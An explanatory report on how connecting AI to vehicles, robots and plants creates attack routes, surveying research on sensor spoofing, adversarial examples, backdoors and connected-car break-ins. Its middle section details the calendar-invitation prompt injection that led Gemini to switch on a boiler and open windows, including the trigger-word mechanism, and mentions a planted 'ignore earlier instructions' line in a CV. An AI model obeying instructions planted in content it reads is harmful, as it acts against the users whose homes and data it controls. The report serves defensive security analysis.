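# How connecting AI to vehicles, robots and industrial plants creates new routes for attack

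## What an attack surface is, and what changes when AI can act on machines

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine such as a car, a drone or a robot. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 96 papers, distinguishes three generations of robots. Early industrial arms repeated fixed movements in tightly ordered surroundings. Later machines planned their own paths from explicit mathematical models. The newest run on foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data. In a robot, this may be a language model that breaks a task into steps, a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text, or a vision-language-action model that turns images and an instruction directly into movements. These robots keep the old weaknesses, such as false sensor signals and insecure communication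 links, and add those of the models, such as misread goals, poisoned documents and tampered components.

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can feed something into a system or take something out of it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists three things an attacker may try at such a point: to enter, to cause an effect, or to extract data. A text-only chatbot has few of these points: the box where the user types, any documents the model can read, the data and files from which the developer built it, and the servers it runs on. A person has to read the chatbot's output, believe it and act on it before it can affect anything physical.

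An attack route is the path from one of those points to a harm. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four parts: the first boundary the attacker breaches, the technique, the components the effect then passes through, and the final consequence. Where a defence belongs depends on where the route starts. For example, better motors will not stop a forged network message from making a robot arm swing into a shelf.

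A trust boundary is a line in a system where something should check data before another part relies on it or acts on it. Drawing the line on a diagram gives no protection unless a mechanism enforces it. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the example of the line between the public internet and a private network, and advises designers to treat data that crosses such a line as untrusted. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, engineers use the word "boundary" for a combination of a place, a policy, and the mechanism that enforces the policy.

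A threat model is a structured account of what needs protection, who might attack it and how, how likely each attack is, and what harm it could cause. Microsoft recommends describing each threat by its attacker, preconditions, action and consequence. For example, a stranger could publish a web page with hidden text. If the chatbot can read web pages, that text could steer its summary and lead it to give the user false advice about a medicine.

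Many chatbots are no longer limited to text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, describes agents as software that prompts a model repeatedly, uses its output to call tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back to the model. When one of those tools controls a brake or a pump, the model's output may operate it with no person in between.

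### The control loop and its points of entry

A machine that acts on the world runs a control loop. It measures a physical state, decides on an action, carries it out and measures again. In simple notation:

- x is the physical state, for example the gap between two cars and their speeds.
- y = h(x) is the measurement that the sensors make of that state.
- u = π(y, c) is the action, which the controller or AI model π chooses from the measurement y and the instructions c.
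- f(x, u) is the next physical state, from which the loop starts again.

*Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems* (2017) uses two added terms, a and b, to model an attacker between the controller and the physical process. The controller receives y + a instead of the sensor reading y, and the machinery receives u + b instead of the command u. Suppose a car's controller holds a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead, and the attacker adds 5 metres to every distance reading. Every component works as designed, but the controller adjusts the speed until the reading is 20 metres, which leaves the car too close, with a true gap of 15 metres.

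*A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) describes replay attacks, in which the attacker replaces current readings with earlier ones from normal operation. An attacker who knows both the physical process and its controller can also fabricate readings that fit the controller's commands. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker stops the feedback by disrupting communication between the supervising computers and the local devices, which requires no false data.

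The two added terms cover false readings and false commands, but leave out the instructions c and the model π. These matter much more once c can be any sentence and π is a neural network that nobody can read line by line. A fuller list has six points of entry.

| Point of entry | Place in the loop | What an attacker does there | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | x | Puts a real object or real text where the machine will see it | Presence at the spot, or a way to leave something there |
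| The sensor signal | y | Feeds a sensor a false physical signal (sensor spoofing), or shows it a pattern that the model will misread | Nearness and often special equipment |
| The instruction channel | c | Speaks, types or plants instructions | A voice, an account, or a document the model will read |
| The model and its training data | π | Implants behaviour before the machine goes into service | Access to the data, the model files or a supplier |
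| The network link | Between the parts | Alters, replays or blocks messages | A foothold on the network or stolen credentials |
| The actuator command | u | Sends commands directly to motors, brakes or valves | Control of a device that can issue them |

Tampering with the model is hard to find by ordinary testing. An attacker can train a backdoor into it, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen word or object appears. Liu and colleagues stress that attackers optimise good backdoors to leave the model's normal performance intact.

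Researchers have not studied these points evenly. Liu and colleagues, who divide the attack surface more finely, into twelve parts, collected 58 attack records up to August 2026. Of these, 29 involve sensors and perception, 29 involve the interface through which a model issues actions, and only 2 involve the model's memory and retrieved documents (one record can count under several headings). Liu and colleagues warn that such counts measure research attention and give little indication of how often real attackers use a route.

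### Adversarial examples and indirect prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In one physical demonstration that Vassilev and colleagues recount, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, which caused a sign classifier to misread them. Attackers find such patterns by optimisation, searching for a small change to the image that pushes the model's answer into a wrong category. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the change, while one without a copy can query the model repeatedly, usually fewer than a thousand times in recent work, or compute the pattern on a substitute model and use it against the target. A pattern that works on stored images may fail on a street, where it also has to work at different distances, at different angles and in different light. Developers can train models on correctly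 labelled adversarial examples, which makes the models harder to fool but usually reduces their accuracy on ordinary images.

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. Without touching the recruiter's system, a candidate hides text in a CV instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) documented such attacks early on, including one in which the researchers planted an instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article for a test search application built on GPT-4 to read. These attacks work because a language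 model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between orders and data. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem, and advises designers to use conventional safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do.

The stickers cause a misreading, whereas the hidden text in the CV works because the model reads it correctly. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for robots. If a pattern corrupts what the camera perceives, the robot needs more robust perception. If the camera reads a planted notice accurately and the robot then acts on it, better vision won't help, and the robot needs a rule about whose words may change its task. A filter for malicious wording would miss many planted notices, because an innocent sentence can do damage when it overrides the owner's instruction.

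### The chatbot and the acting system compared

A conventional robot takes structured goals, sensor streams and a fixed set of software calls. A foundation model adds free-form speech, text visible in the robot's surroundings, retrieved documents, past interactions and messages from other machines. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker can use any of these to influence physical movement without breaking into a motor controller.

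Whether more people can reach those inputs depends on where the machine is. A chatbot on the open web takes text from anyone with a connection, while a robot in a locked factory may be out of nearly everyone's reach. If the machine is in a public place, passers-by can also reach it, since they can hold something up in front of its camera without an account or password. But they have to be there or leave something behind, which takes effort and risks discovery.

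The time available for checking differs more sharply. A user can spend an hour over a chatbot's answer, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, and a check that takes longer than the control loop allows is useless. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that errors can also compound: a small misperception leads to a slightly wrong movement, the movement changes what the sensors pick up next, and the deviation grows without any single component failing badly. Slower processes allow more time to respond. The level in a large water tank may take hours to become dangerous, so an operator has time to act, provided the readings on the screen are accurate.

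A collision or a dropped load cannot be undone, whereas people can discard or correct a wrong answer. Text can still cause permanent harm, for example by revealing a secret. Screening actions against an approved list is not enough to prevent physical accidents. Ma and colleagues point out that the same movement can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, depending on the robot's posture, the friction of a surface or who is standing nearby.

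Chatbots compare least favourably with AI that acts on machines in the risk of many copies failing together. Millions of people may use one model, and an attack that works on it for one user may well work for the rest. Still, each harm depends on a separate person's decision. A fleet of vehicles with the same model, software and cloud service can act on the same fault at the same moment, on the same roads. Buying from different suppliers gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Vassilev and colleagues report findings that separately trained models learn overlapping boundaries between categories. The number of machines affected depends on the route of attack. A doctored sign affects the machines that pass it, whereas a corrupted update or a compromised cloud service can affect the whole fleet.

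### Limits and safety equipment

Machines also have protections that a chatbot lacks. A robot arm cannot lift more than its motors allow, and an interlock, a device that blocks an action unless some condition holds, can keep the arm still while a gate is open. Many plants have a safety instrumented system, separate equipment that shuts down a process when it leaves safe limits. CyBOK's *The Cyber Security Body Of Knowledge* (2019) lists overcurrent protection, automatic load shedding and fault-tolerant design among the established protections of physical systems. None of this equipment has to understand language, so an attacker cannot get past it with wording alone. David C recommends this sort of safeguard, outside the model, to designers of ordinary AI applications.

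A malicious instruction to a robot succeeds only if the model complies, the planner produces a workable plan, and the hardware can carry it out. Liu and colleagues find that many attacks get the model to comply but fail physically because the arm cannot reach, a collision limit intervenes, or the robot lacks the necessary skill. Researchers who count every failure to refuse as a successful attack therefore overstate the physical danger.

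This protection has limits. Engineers designed much of it to handle natural events and breakdowns, not an attacker who can choose when to strike. It also has to be independent of the controller. If an emergency stop relies on the same sensor as the controller, one false signal defeats both. Some machines also have no state that is safe everywhere. Stopping is usually right for a robot arm but can be wrong for a car on a level crossing. Ma and colleagues caution that a series of individually permissible actions can add up to a dangerous one, which a device that checks one limit at a time may not catch.

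### Attacks and accidents

An attack differs from an accident in that an adversary intends the result, though the physical outcome may be identical. A car's failure to detect an obstacle is an accident if poor light caused it, but an attack if someone put a pattern on the obstacle to cause it. Vassilev and colleagues therefore exclude ordinary flaws and inaccuracies from their taxonomy. The distinction also matters when counting incidents, since a fleet that stops because of a software fault is not evidence of an attack.

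Accidents are nevertheless useful to people planning an attack or a defence. Each one shows that a certain condition can lead to a certain harm in a real system, even with its safety equipment in place, and an attacker who can recreate the condition may be able to cause the same harm. Microsoft tells designers to study past incidents and to ask what happens if a component they rely on becomes unavailable, which an outage shows directly. An accident does not show whether someone could create the condition on purpose, at a chosen time and with reasonable resources. Engineers estimate that separately, with an attack feasibility rating.

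## A home assistant hijacked through calendar invitations

Gemini, an assistant built on Google's main family of language models, which is also called Gemini, answers questions, reads its user's email and calendar, and operates household devices through Google Home, the company's smart-home software. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) made it switch on a boiler, turn on lights and open windows by sending calendar invitations, without altering the model or breaking into any of the devices. The assistant already had its owner's permission to operate them, so the researchers only had to give it an instruction it would follow.

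Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the demonstration, which took place in a Tel Aviv apartment where the lights, the boiler and the shutters over four windows were all connected. The researchers used real devices and only their own accounts.

### From the invitation to the boiler

A general language model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash or 1.5 Pro, acts as the assistant's orchestrator. It takes the user's request, plans the steps and hands each one to a specialised agent. The calendar agent can list and delete appointments, the Google Home agent can operate devices, and on Android phones a utilities agent can open other apps.

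The attack is an indirect prompt injection. The attacker writes instructions into the title of a meeting and sends the invitation to the victim's email address. Depending on the victim's settings, the meeting may appear in the calendar before the victim responds to the invitation. When the victim later asks the assistant about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetches them and passes their titles, including the attacker's, to the orchestrator. The orchestrator treats the attacker's title as a user instruction to wait for an everyday word such as "thanks". When the victim thanks the assistant, the orchestrator calls the Google Home agent, which turns on the boiler.

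The victim therefore has to ask about the calendar and reply politely, both of which are routine. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because it needs some action from the victim, but one that most people perform several times a day anyway. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks down a version of the attack that starts a video call, notes that the instruction in the planted title can take effect again whenever the user asks about calendar events, though not reliably.

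Google had already put boundaries between the agents. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent shared only its output, not its working material. But the calendar agent's output contained a title that an outsider had written, and the orchestrator treated it like a sentence from the user. The assistant lacked a trust boundary between text it had fetched and instructions it should obey. The next step also had no effective check on whether the request to operate the boiler had come from the user or from the calendar.

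Google DeepMind's report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that this risk comes with tools that have to read untrusted data. A vehicle that obeys text on a road sign has the same weakness, as does a language model that advises plant operators based on documents other people can edit.

### What the researchers showed, and how they rated it

The study lists 14 attacks in five classes: corrupting a single conversation, corrupting the assistant's saved memory, misusing the agent that read the planted text, calling a different agent, and opening other apps on the phone. Three of the attacks operate household devices.

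Nassi and colleagues refer to videos of all 14, but in their text they describe new demonstrations of only 11. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier blog post by another researcher. They infer phishing from a demonstration in which the assistant recommended a link they chose, and they describe a self-spreading worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

To rate the attacks, they adapted ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Their likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. The attacker has a laptop (3) and a computing graduate's skills (2), can attack at any time (3), knows the victim's email address (2), needs less than a day to prepare (3) and relies on a routine action by the victim (2). The average is 2.5, and a score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The impact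 score is the worst of four grades, for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. A matrix combines likelihood and impact into a risk rating.

| Result | What the assistant used | What the victim must still do | Risk rating | Estimated rating with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive message read aloud | Its own reply | Nothing | High | Low |
| Phishing link | Its own reply | Open the link and enter details | Very high | Medium |
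| Meeting titles sent to an outsider | Web browser | Nothing | Very high | Medium |
| Boiler or lights switched on | Google Home | Nothing | High | Low |
| Windows opened | Google Home | Nothing | Critical | Medium |
| Live video of the victim | Zoom | Nothing | Critical | Medium |

The study reports that 73% of the threats are rated high or above, but its own list has ten out of 14, or 71%.

Nassi and colleagues rate opening the windows as critical because of the damage to privacy, since someone could photograph the resident through the opening. They rate the safety damage one step lower, as severe, because a burglar could climb in. The study describes windows opening, but Wired describes shutters rolling up. The burglary risk may be lower with shutters, because raising one exposes a room to view without necessarily letting anyone in.

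The "very likely" score measures how easy an attack would be, much like an attack feasibility rating, rather than how many people attempt it. The score can therefore be right even if such attacks are rare. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management at Google, told Wired that malicious hackers had not exploited these flaws and that prompt injection in the real world was "exceedingly rare".

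### Could a stranger do it?

Wen also contended that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add invitations to a calendar. If so, a stranger's invitation might never have reached an ordinary user's assistant. The researchers replied that they had shown some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles. That answers the objection for some attacks, such as the theft of emails and the video call, which they demonstrated by email. The reply is weaker for the household devices, because those demonstrations used instructions in meeting titles. An email subject would probably have worked there too, since the orchestrator reads both, but the study does not report testing this.

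Google Calendar's invitation setting gives less protection against people the victim knows. It can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The known-senders option lets through invitations from a colleague, a spouse or a former friend, and Nassi and colleagues count such people among the likely attackers. They add that an earlier exchange of emails may be enough to make a sender "known".

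The scoring leaves out another obstacle. The researchers knew which devices the apartment contained, but a stranger with only an email address would have to guess whether the victim's home had a connected boiler or window. Guessing takes little effort, however, because the attacker can send the same invitation to thousands of people and does not need it to work in any particular home. The study does not give success rates, so its demonstrations show that the attack could work but not how often it would.

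### The same invitation in a text-only assistant

The same invitation could still do harm if the assistant could only read the calendar and answer in text. In one demonstration, the assistant told its user that a medical test had found a disease and that their family hated them. It could also recommend a bad investment or present a link to a fraudulent site. It might leak data if the app loaded an image from an address the attacker chose, which is one reason Google's app does not display external images. But the attacker would have had to persuade someone in the apartment to warm the water or move the shutters.

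The researchers rate some digital effects as highly as physical ones. They class the abusive message and switching on the boiler as high risks, and stealing emails and opening the windows as critical. A resident can switch off a boiler in seconds, whereas a stolen email can't be recalled. When the assistant acts with no person in between, the possible harm depends on what it can operate. The researchers reserve their highest grade for safety damage for outcomes that threaten life, such as someone remotely hijacking the user's car while it is moving. An instruction no more sophisticated than the one in the invitation could cause this if the assistant could control the car.

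### Confirmation and filtering

The researchers reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to its request for 90 days to prepare fixes. In a statement printed with the study, Google called the scenarios "theoretical" but credited the researchers with helping it "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five layers of protection:

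- Classifiers, which are separate machine-learning models, look for malicious instructions in emails and files and remove them before the assistant answers.
- Reminders placed around the retrieved text tell the model to keep to the user's task.
- Link checks remove suspicious web addresses.
- Confirmation requests ask the user to approve certain risky actions.
- Notices tell users when the system has blocked an attack.

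Nassi and colleagues say these measures were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their tests. Google says it then extended confirmation to risky operations involving device control, improved the classifiers, and reran the researchers' attacks with many variations. Its statement gives no figures for the reruns.

A classifier used as a filter has to recognise a malicious sentence however it is phrased, and anything it misses reaches the model. A confirmation request can work whatever the invitation's wording, as long as ordinary software blocks each sensitive command, such as opening a window, until the resident taps "yes", and the model cannot supply the "yes" itself.

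If an assistant asks for confirmation too often, residents may approve requests out of habit. Nassi and colleagues propose asking only when an operation comes after the assistant has read outside material. A direct request to turn on the lights would then go through at once, while the same command after a calendar summary would need approval. Users would also have to give approval when they want the calendar to control the house, for example to have the heating on before guests arrive.

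The researchers also suggest running the same request twice, once with the outside text and once without it. If the boiler comes on only in the run that includes the meeting title, the assistant should ask the user before acting. A countdown with a cancel button could serve as a last resort, but the researchers leave it out of their risk estimates because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. Asking for confirmation has the same problem to a lesser degree.

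The researchers estimate that an attacker facing a combination of such defences would need advanced AI skills, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and months of preparation. That lowers the likelihood score from 2.5 to about 1.2, or "unlikely", and produces the lower ratings in the last column of the table. The researchers judged how hard a bypass would be without building the combined defences and attacking them.

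### Whether the defences have held

In August 2025, less than two months after Google supplied its statement, the security firm SafeBreach reported another attack to the company. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* describes how text in ordinary message notifications got past Google's safeguards and could again reach Google Home devices. Google fixed the flaw in mid-November 2025 by improving its classifiers, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence that attackers had exploited the flaw.

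SafeBreach had an advantage that most attackers lack, because Or Yair, who published the new work, was also one of the three researchers behind the calendar study. Google's defences differed from the combination in the risk estimates. Even so, the new attack is a reason to doubt that a few added layers of defence make such attacks "unlikely". It used a different source of text to reach the same household devices, which suggests that securing one source at a time will not be enough.

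Tests on fixed sets of known attacks tend to overstate how well a defence works, because a real attacker can study the defence and adjust. SecurityWeek reports that in Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 2.0, attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more often in 16 of 24 cases. Google responded by training Gemini 2.5 on injections that an automated attacker kept generating.

Broader studies from 2026 examined the same kinds of defence, though not on household devices. *INFUSE* (2026) put 19 models through 41,824 attack runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant. Classifiers designed for harmful conversations did poorly at spotting instructions planted in an agent's surroundings, but that result may not apply to Google's classifiers, which the company built to detect injections. Strengthening the model's own instructions was the most effective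 single defence, though the effect on usefulness varied from model to model. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several of the defences it examined made agents more susceptible to planted instructions.

Google says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. In its guidance on secure agents, it argues for combining defences that rely on a model's judgement with fixed controls that limit what an agent can do. In a home, the simplest fixed control is not to give the assistant access to a device. Nassi and colleagues advise users to keep the assistant's permissions to a minimum. A resident who disconnects the windows from Gemini can still ask it about the week's appointments.

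## Remote break-ins to connected cars

Even a car driven by a human has many points of entry for an attacker. It exchanges data over a mobile connection, Bluetooth and often Wi-Fi. Its owner can unlock it from a phone, and its manufacturer can read its faults and replace its software remotely. Inside, dozens of small computers control the engine, brakes, steering, doors and screens, and send each other messages over shared wiring. Help Net Security's *Connected cars are racing ahead, but security is stuck in neutral* (2025) describes how an intruder can move deeper through the CAN bus, the internal network that connects the brakes, steering and acceleration. An ordinary CAN message carries no proof of which computer sent it, so a forged brake command can look identical to a real one.

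Companies other than the carmaker introduce some of the vulnerabilities. UC San Diego's *2 million cars with anti theft systems installed by dealers* describes an anti-theft device that dealers have installed in an estimated 2.2 million or more cars. A thief within Bluetooth range could use it to unlock the doors, but would still need a locksmith's tools to drive the car away.

### From the entertainment system to the brakes

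Centrum.cz's *Moderní auta mají nebezpečné slabiny. Hackeři mohou ovládnout vaše brzdy* recounts how the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee's steering and brakes in 2015. They broke in through the car's entertainment system, Uconnect, over the mobile network from miles away. Uconnect could not send driving commands itself, but a chip beside it was connected to the CAN bus, which carries those commands, so they replaced the chip's software with their own. The chip should have kept the entertainment system separate from the driving controls, but it accepted new software without checking who had written it.

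Miller and Valasek could cut the drive to the wheels at motorway speed and disable the brakes at low speed, but they could turn the steering wheel only while the car was reversing slowly. The steering computer normally took such commands from the parking assistant and rejected them at higher speeds. This check still limited a remote attacker after the chip had failed, but a year later the pair got round it with a laptop connected directly to the car.

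Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's manufacturer, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States to fix their software, according to Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik*. The company could not send the update over the air, so owners had to install it from a USB stick or visit a dealer.

A similar path still worked on another car ten years later. AutoSpies' *Hackers Discover SEVERE Vulnerability With Nissan Leaf* reports that the security firm PCAutomotive entered a 2020 Nissan Leaf through the Bluetooth function of its entertainment system and crossed to the internal network. The researchers then set up access over the mobile network so they could operate the steering from anywhere with an internet connection. An attacker would have to be close to the car only for the first step.

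### Break-ins through a carmaker's servers

An attack like the one on the Jeep takes detailed knowledge of one model's electronics. Phone apps have made an easier method possible. When an owner taps "unlock", the app sends the request to the carmaker's server, which checks the account and then sends a command that the car accepts. An attacker who can impersonate the owner or an employee to the server does not need to break into the car.

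In *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry*, the security researcher Sam Curry recalls noticing that nearly every car made in the previous five years had almost identical remote functions. A flaw in the servers behind them could let a stranger track, unlock, start or stop a car. In November 2024 he and Shubham Shah found such a flaw in an administration panel for Subaru's connected services. *Hacking Subaru*, Curry's account, describes taking over a car in about ten seconds knowing only its number plate, and retrieving more than a year of its location history. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours. Dealers' systems can give similar access. DEF CON's *Unexpected Connections* (2025) announces a talk on flaws in a large carmaker's dealer platform that let an outsider create an administrator account for the whole country.

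In November 2026 Shah and Curry published findings on two more carmakers, which they did not name. They could unlock and start any of the first company's connected cars in the United States, and unlock the second company's in the United States, Canada and Australia. They could also see each car's location, mileage, fuel level and door status, along with its owner's personal details.

Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock* describes ordinary web security mistakes at the second carmaker. A login page for internal testing was open to the internet, and code that anyone could download contained administrators' passwords. An unprotected function let the researchers overwrite any user's password, and the Australian service let them skip the second login check. Together these flaws allowed them to impersonate any customer, and they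 opened a test car's doors by remote command. An AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, found the password function for them by guessing addresses on the server.

The researchers did not gain control of steering or braking. They had taken over a customer's account, which can normally do only what the app offers. This limits the physical danger, but an engine started remotely in a closed garage can still fill the garage with carbon monoxide. Curry said in PortSwigger's *Grand hack auto*, an article on his earlier work, that remote access mostly allowed tracking, unlocking and starting cars. He worried that market pressure would lead companies to add remote driving functions without securing them properly.

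In 2025, the security company Kaspersky presented an audit of one car manufacturer that started from a previously unknown flaw in a contractor's public web application. According to ohsem.me's *kaspersky vulnerabilities in telematics system* (2025), the flaw led to the telematics system, which exchanges data and commands with all of the manufacturer's connected vehicles. An attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while a car was moving, without being near the car or relying on a mistake by its owner. Kaspersky did not name the manufacturer, so outsiders cannot easily check the finding.

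### The study of 413 reported flaws

Srijita Basu and four colleagues at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology examined whether car security flaws in general have moved towards outside services. Market Business News describes their study, published in *Software Quality Journal* in September 2026, in *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services*. The researchers collected 413 automotive flaws from the US National Vulnerability Database, all reported between January 2022 and September 2024, and checked them against other security sources. They sorted the flaws by severity, affected software and the stage of development at which they arose.

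External applications (phone apps, websites and cloud services) accounted for 36.2% of the flaws, and software built into the vehicle, such as satellite navigation and keyless entry, for 23.5%. The University of Gothenburg says the external share has nearly tripled from the level in studies covering 2010 to 2019. To check whether a different way of sorting the flaws explained the rise, the researchers also applied the earlier method to the newer records. The external share still went up, according to TRT Haber's *Arabanızın en büyük güvenlik zafiyeti beklenmedik bir yerde olabilir*.

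About 45% of the 413 flaws had a high severity rating. The share rated critical, the highest rating, rose from 5% in 2019 to 16% in 2023, according to Centrum.cz. Many of the flaws were familiar web problems, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary input field.

These figures are weak evidence of how often criminals break into cars. Sözcü reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period appear in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Basu stresses that the findings do not mean that every reported flaw can be used remotely or gives access to driving controls. The rise in the external share may partly reflect where people look for flaws, because anyone with a computer can probe a website, whereas testing a brake controller requires the part or the car.

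*Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) reports a similar result from another collection of flaws. Of these, 321 (49.5%) were outside the vehicle, including 245 in cloud platforms. Its outside category is broader because it includes charging points. Some of the phone apps in the collection used only the vehicle identification number to identify which car to control, and on many cars a passer-by can read that number through the windscreen.

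### The Volkswagen ID.4 and its slow repair

Flaws inside the car itself remain, and they can take far longer to fix. In November 2026 the Hungarian firm PCA Cyber Security, formerly PCAutomotive, showed journalists from *The Times* how it could take over functions of a Volkswagen ID.4 electric car. The researchers used a computer outside the car to track its position, operate the heating, wipers and sunroof, read messages and contacts on a connected phone, and record a conversation through the emergency-call microphone. Focus.ua's *Програмне забезпечення автомобілів має сотні вразливостей* reports a comparable break-in to the BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pick-up, in which researchers gained access to its location, phone calls, headlights and wipers.

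The attack on the ID.4 starts with four flaws, called PerfektBlue, in Bluetooth software from the supplier OpenSynergy. Cybernews' *Experts hacked Volkswagen systems to turn up heat and secretly listen* reports that once the researchers were inside, an administrator account with no password gave them wider access. They then used further weaknesses to get past the barrier around the entertainment system.

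An attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, and someone in the car normally has to accept a pairing request. Autotypos' *«Χάκαραν» αυτοκίνητο και απέκτησαν πρόσβαση στο μικρόφωνο και τις λειτουργίες του* (2026) says that the researchers' demonstration required access to the car's interior, and that the pairing request was an alternative route. These conditions make the attack much harder to repeat across many cars than a server break-in. Volkswagen says an attacker could not reach the steering, brakes or accelerator, and the researchers did not demonstrate control of any of them. The researchers' earlier work on the Leaf is a reason to test Volkswagen's claim independently.

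Dates in other accounts put the repair time at more than the 18 months given by Cybernews. PCA alerted Volkswagen on 19 June 2024, the day it confirmed the flaws in the ID.4, according to Infobae's *Investigadores espiaron conversaciones y siguieron por GPS a un Volkswagen ID.4* (2026). OpenSynergy, the supplier, sent patches to its customers in September 2024, according to its own statement, *PerfektBlue*. PCA published its findings in July 2025. The correction for the oldest affected software began reaching cars only in November 2026, 29 months after the warning and 16 months after publication.

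The supply chain caused part of the delay. CyberScoop's *Researchers identify critical vulnerabilities in automotive Bluetooth systems* reports that some carmakers had still not received OpenSynergy's patches in June 2025. Volkswagen says it fixed its newer software quickly, but for older versions it had to change its planned update schedule and repeat its approval process. Clubic's *Écoute de l'habitacle et suivi GPS* (2026) explains that cars with version 3 or 5 of the software can receive the fix over the air, while those with version 4 must go to a workshop. Volkswagen has not announced a recall.

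The two carmakers that Shah and Curry warned in 2026 fixed the flaws in about two hours, according to Cybernews. A break-in to a server threatens many more cars than a flaw inside the car does, but a company can fix a server for all its customers at once. A fix to software in cars has to work on every version already on the road, and a bad one could leave drivers stranded. As a result, a flaw inside the car can stay open for years after outsiders know about it.

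### The manufacturer's own access

The software update that closes Volkswagen's Bluetooth flaws also changes the car's physical behaviour. *VW bringt Batterie-Vorkonditionierung per Update in ältere ID.-Modelle* (2026) lists new temperature control for the high-voltage battery, steadier charging and changes to the electric door handles. Anyone who controls the channel that delivers such updates can change how a car behaves without finding a flaw in the car. Help Net Security warns that compromised software could spread through over-the-air updates to large numbers of vehicles at once.

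Carmakers can protect software updates with digital signatures. The company signs each update with a secret key, and the car installs only updates whose signature it can verify. This stops a stranger from sending false software, but doesn't help if an intruder steals the key or the manufacturer itself means harm. Volkswagen is releasing its update in stages, starting with a limited number of cars. A staged release can reveal an accidental fault before it spreads, but it may miss malicious code that stays inactive until a chosen date.

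Manufacturers also build in remote commands for legitimate purposes. Ford's phone app lets owners stop a stolen car's engine from starting, according to AutoTechInsight's *Ford expands remote engine killswitch to more US models*. An attacker who took over the owner's account, or the servers behind it, might use the same function to strand the owner.

Ruter, the public transport authority for the Oslo area, examined this kind of access in 2025. It tested two buses underground, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Yutong could connect to its bus over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, and this access included the controls for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the company could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL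 bus could not receive software over the air.

Ruter had found a capability, not evidence that Yutong had misused it or planned to. Yutong said it complies with local laws and uses vehicle data for maintenance and improvement. Ruter decided to set stricter security requirements for future purchases and to work on ways to inspect incoming signals before they reach a bus. Such a filter would make the operator less dependent on the manufacturer's good faith, but it could also delay an urgent security fix.

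In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security adopted a rule against certain connected-car technology from companies with Chinese or Russian ties. The rule as adopted bans their software for handling a passenger car's outside communications, or for driving it without constant human supervision, from model year 2027. On that timetable, the software ban applies to the new models that reached dealers during 2026. The ban on communications hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule leaves out heavy vehicles, including city buses like the one Ruter tested.

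The bureau argued that the Chinese or Russian government could force a company under its authority to hand over data or to misuse its access to cars. Inspecting the cars before sale would not remove this risk, because a manufacturer can change the software afterwards. The Chinese government objected that the US government was stretching the definition of national security to keep out competitors. Carmakers asked for more time because a modern car contains parts and code from several layers of suppliers.

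A company's country of origin is also a poor guide to the quality of its software. The PerfektBlue flaws were in a German supplier's product, and Shah and Curry mostly found mistakes in how carmakers had set up their own services. A ban on Chinese and Russian software would not have prevented either problem. The rule addresses deliberate harm by a supplier, which better programming would not prevent. The case for it therefore depends on how likely a government is to order such harm, which Ruter's test could not measure.

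### What automated driving adds

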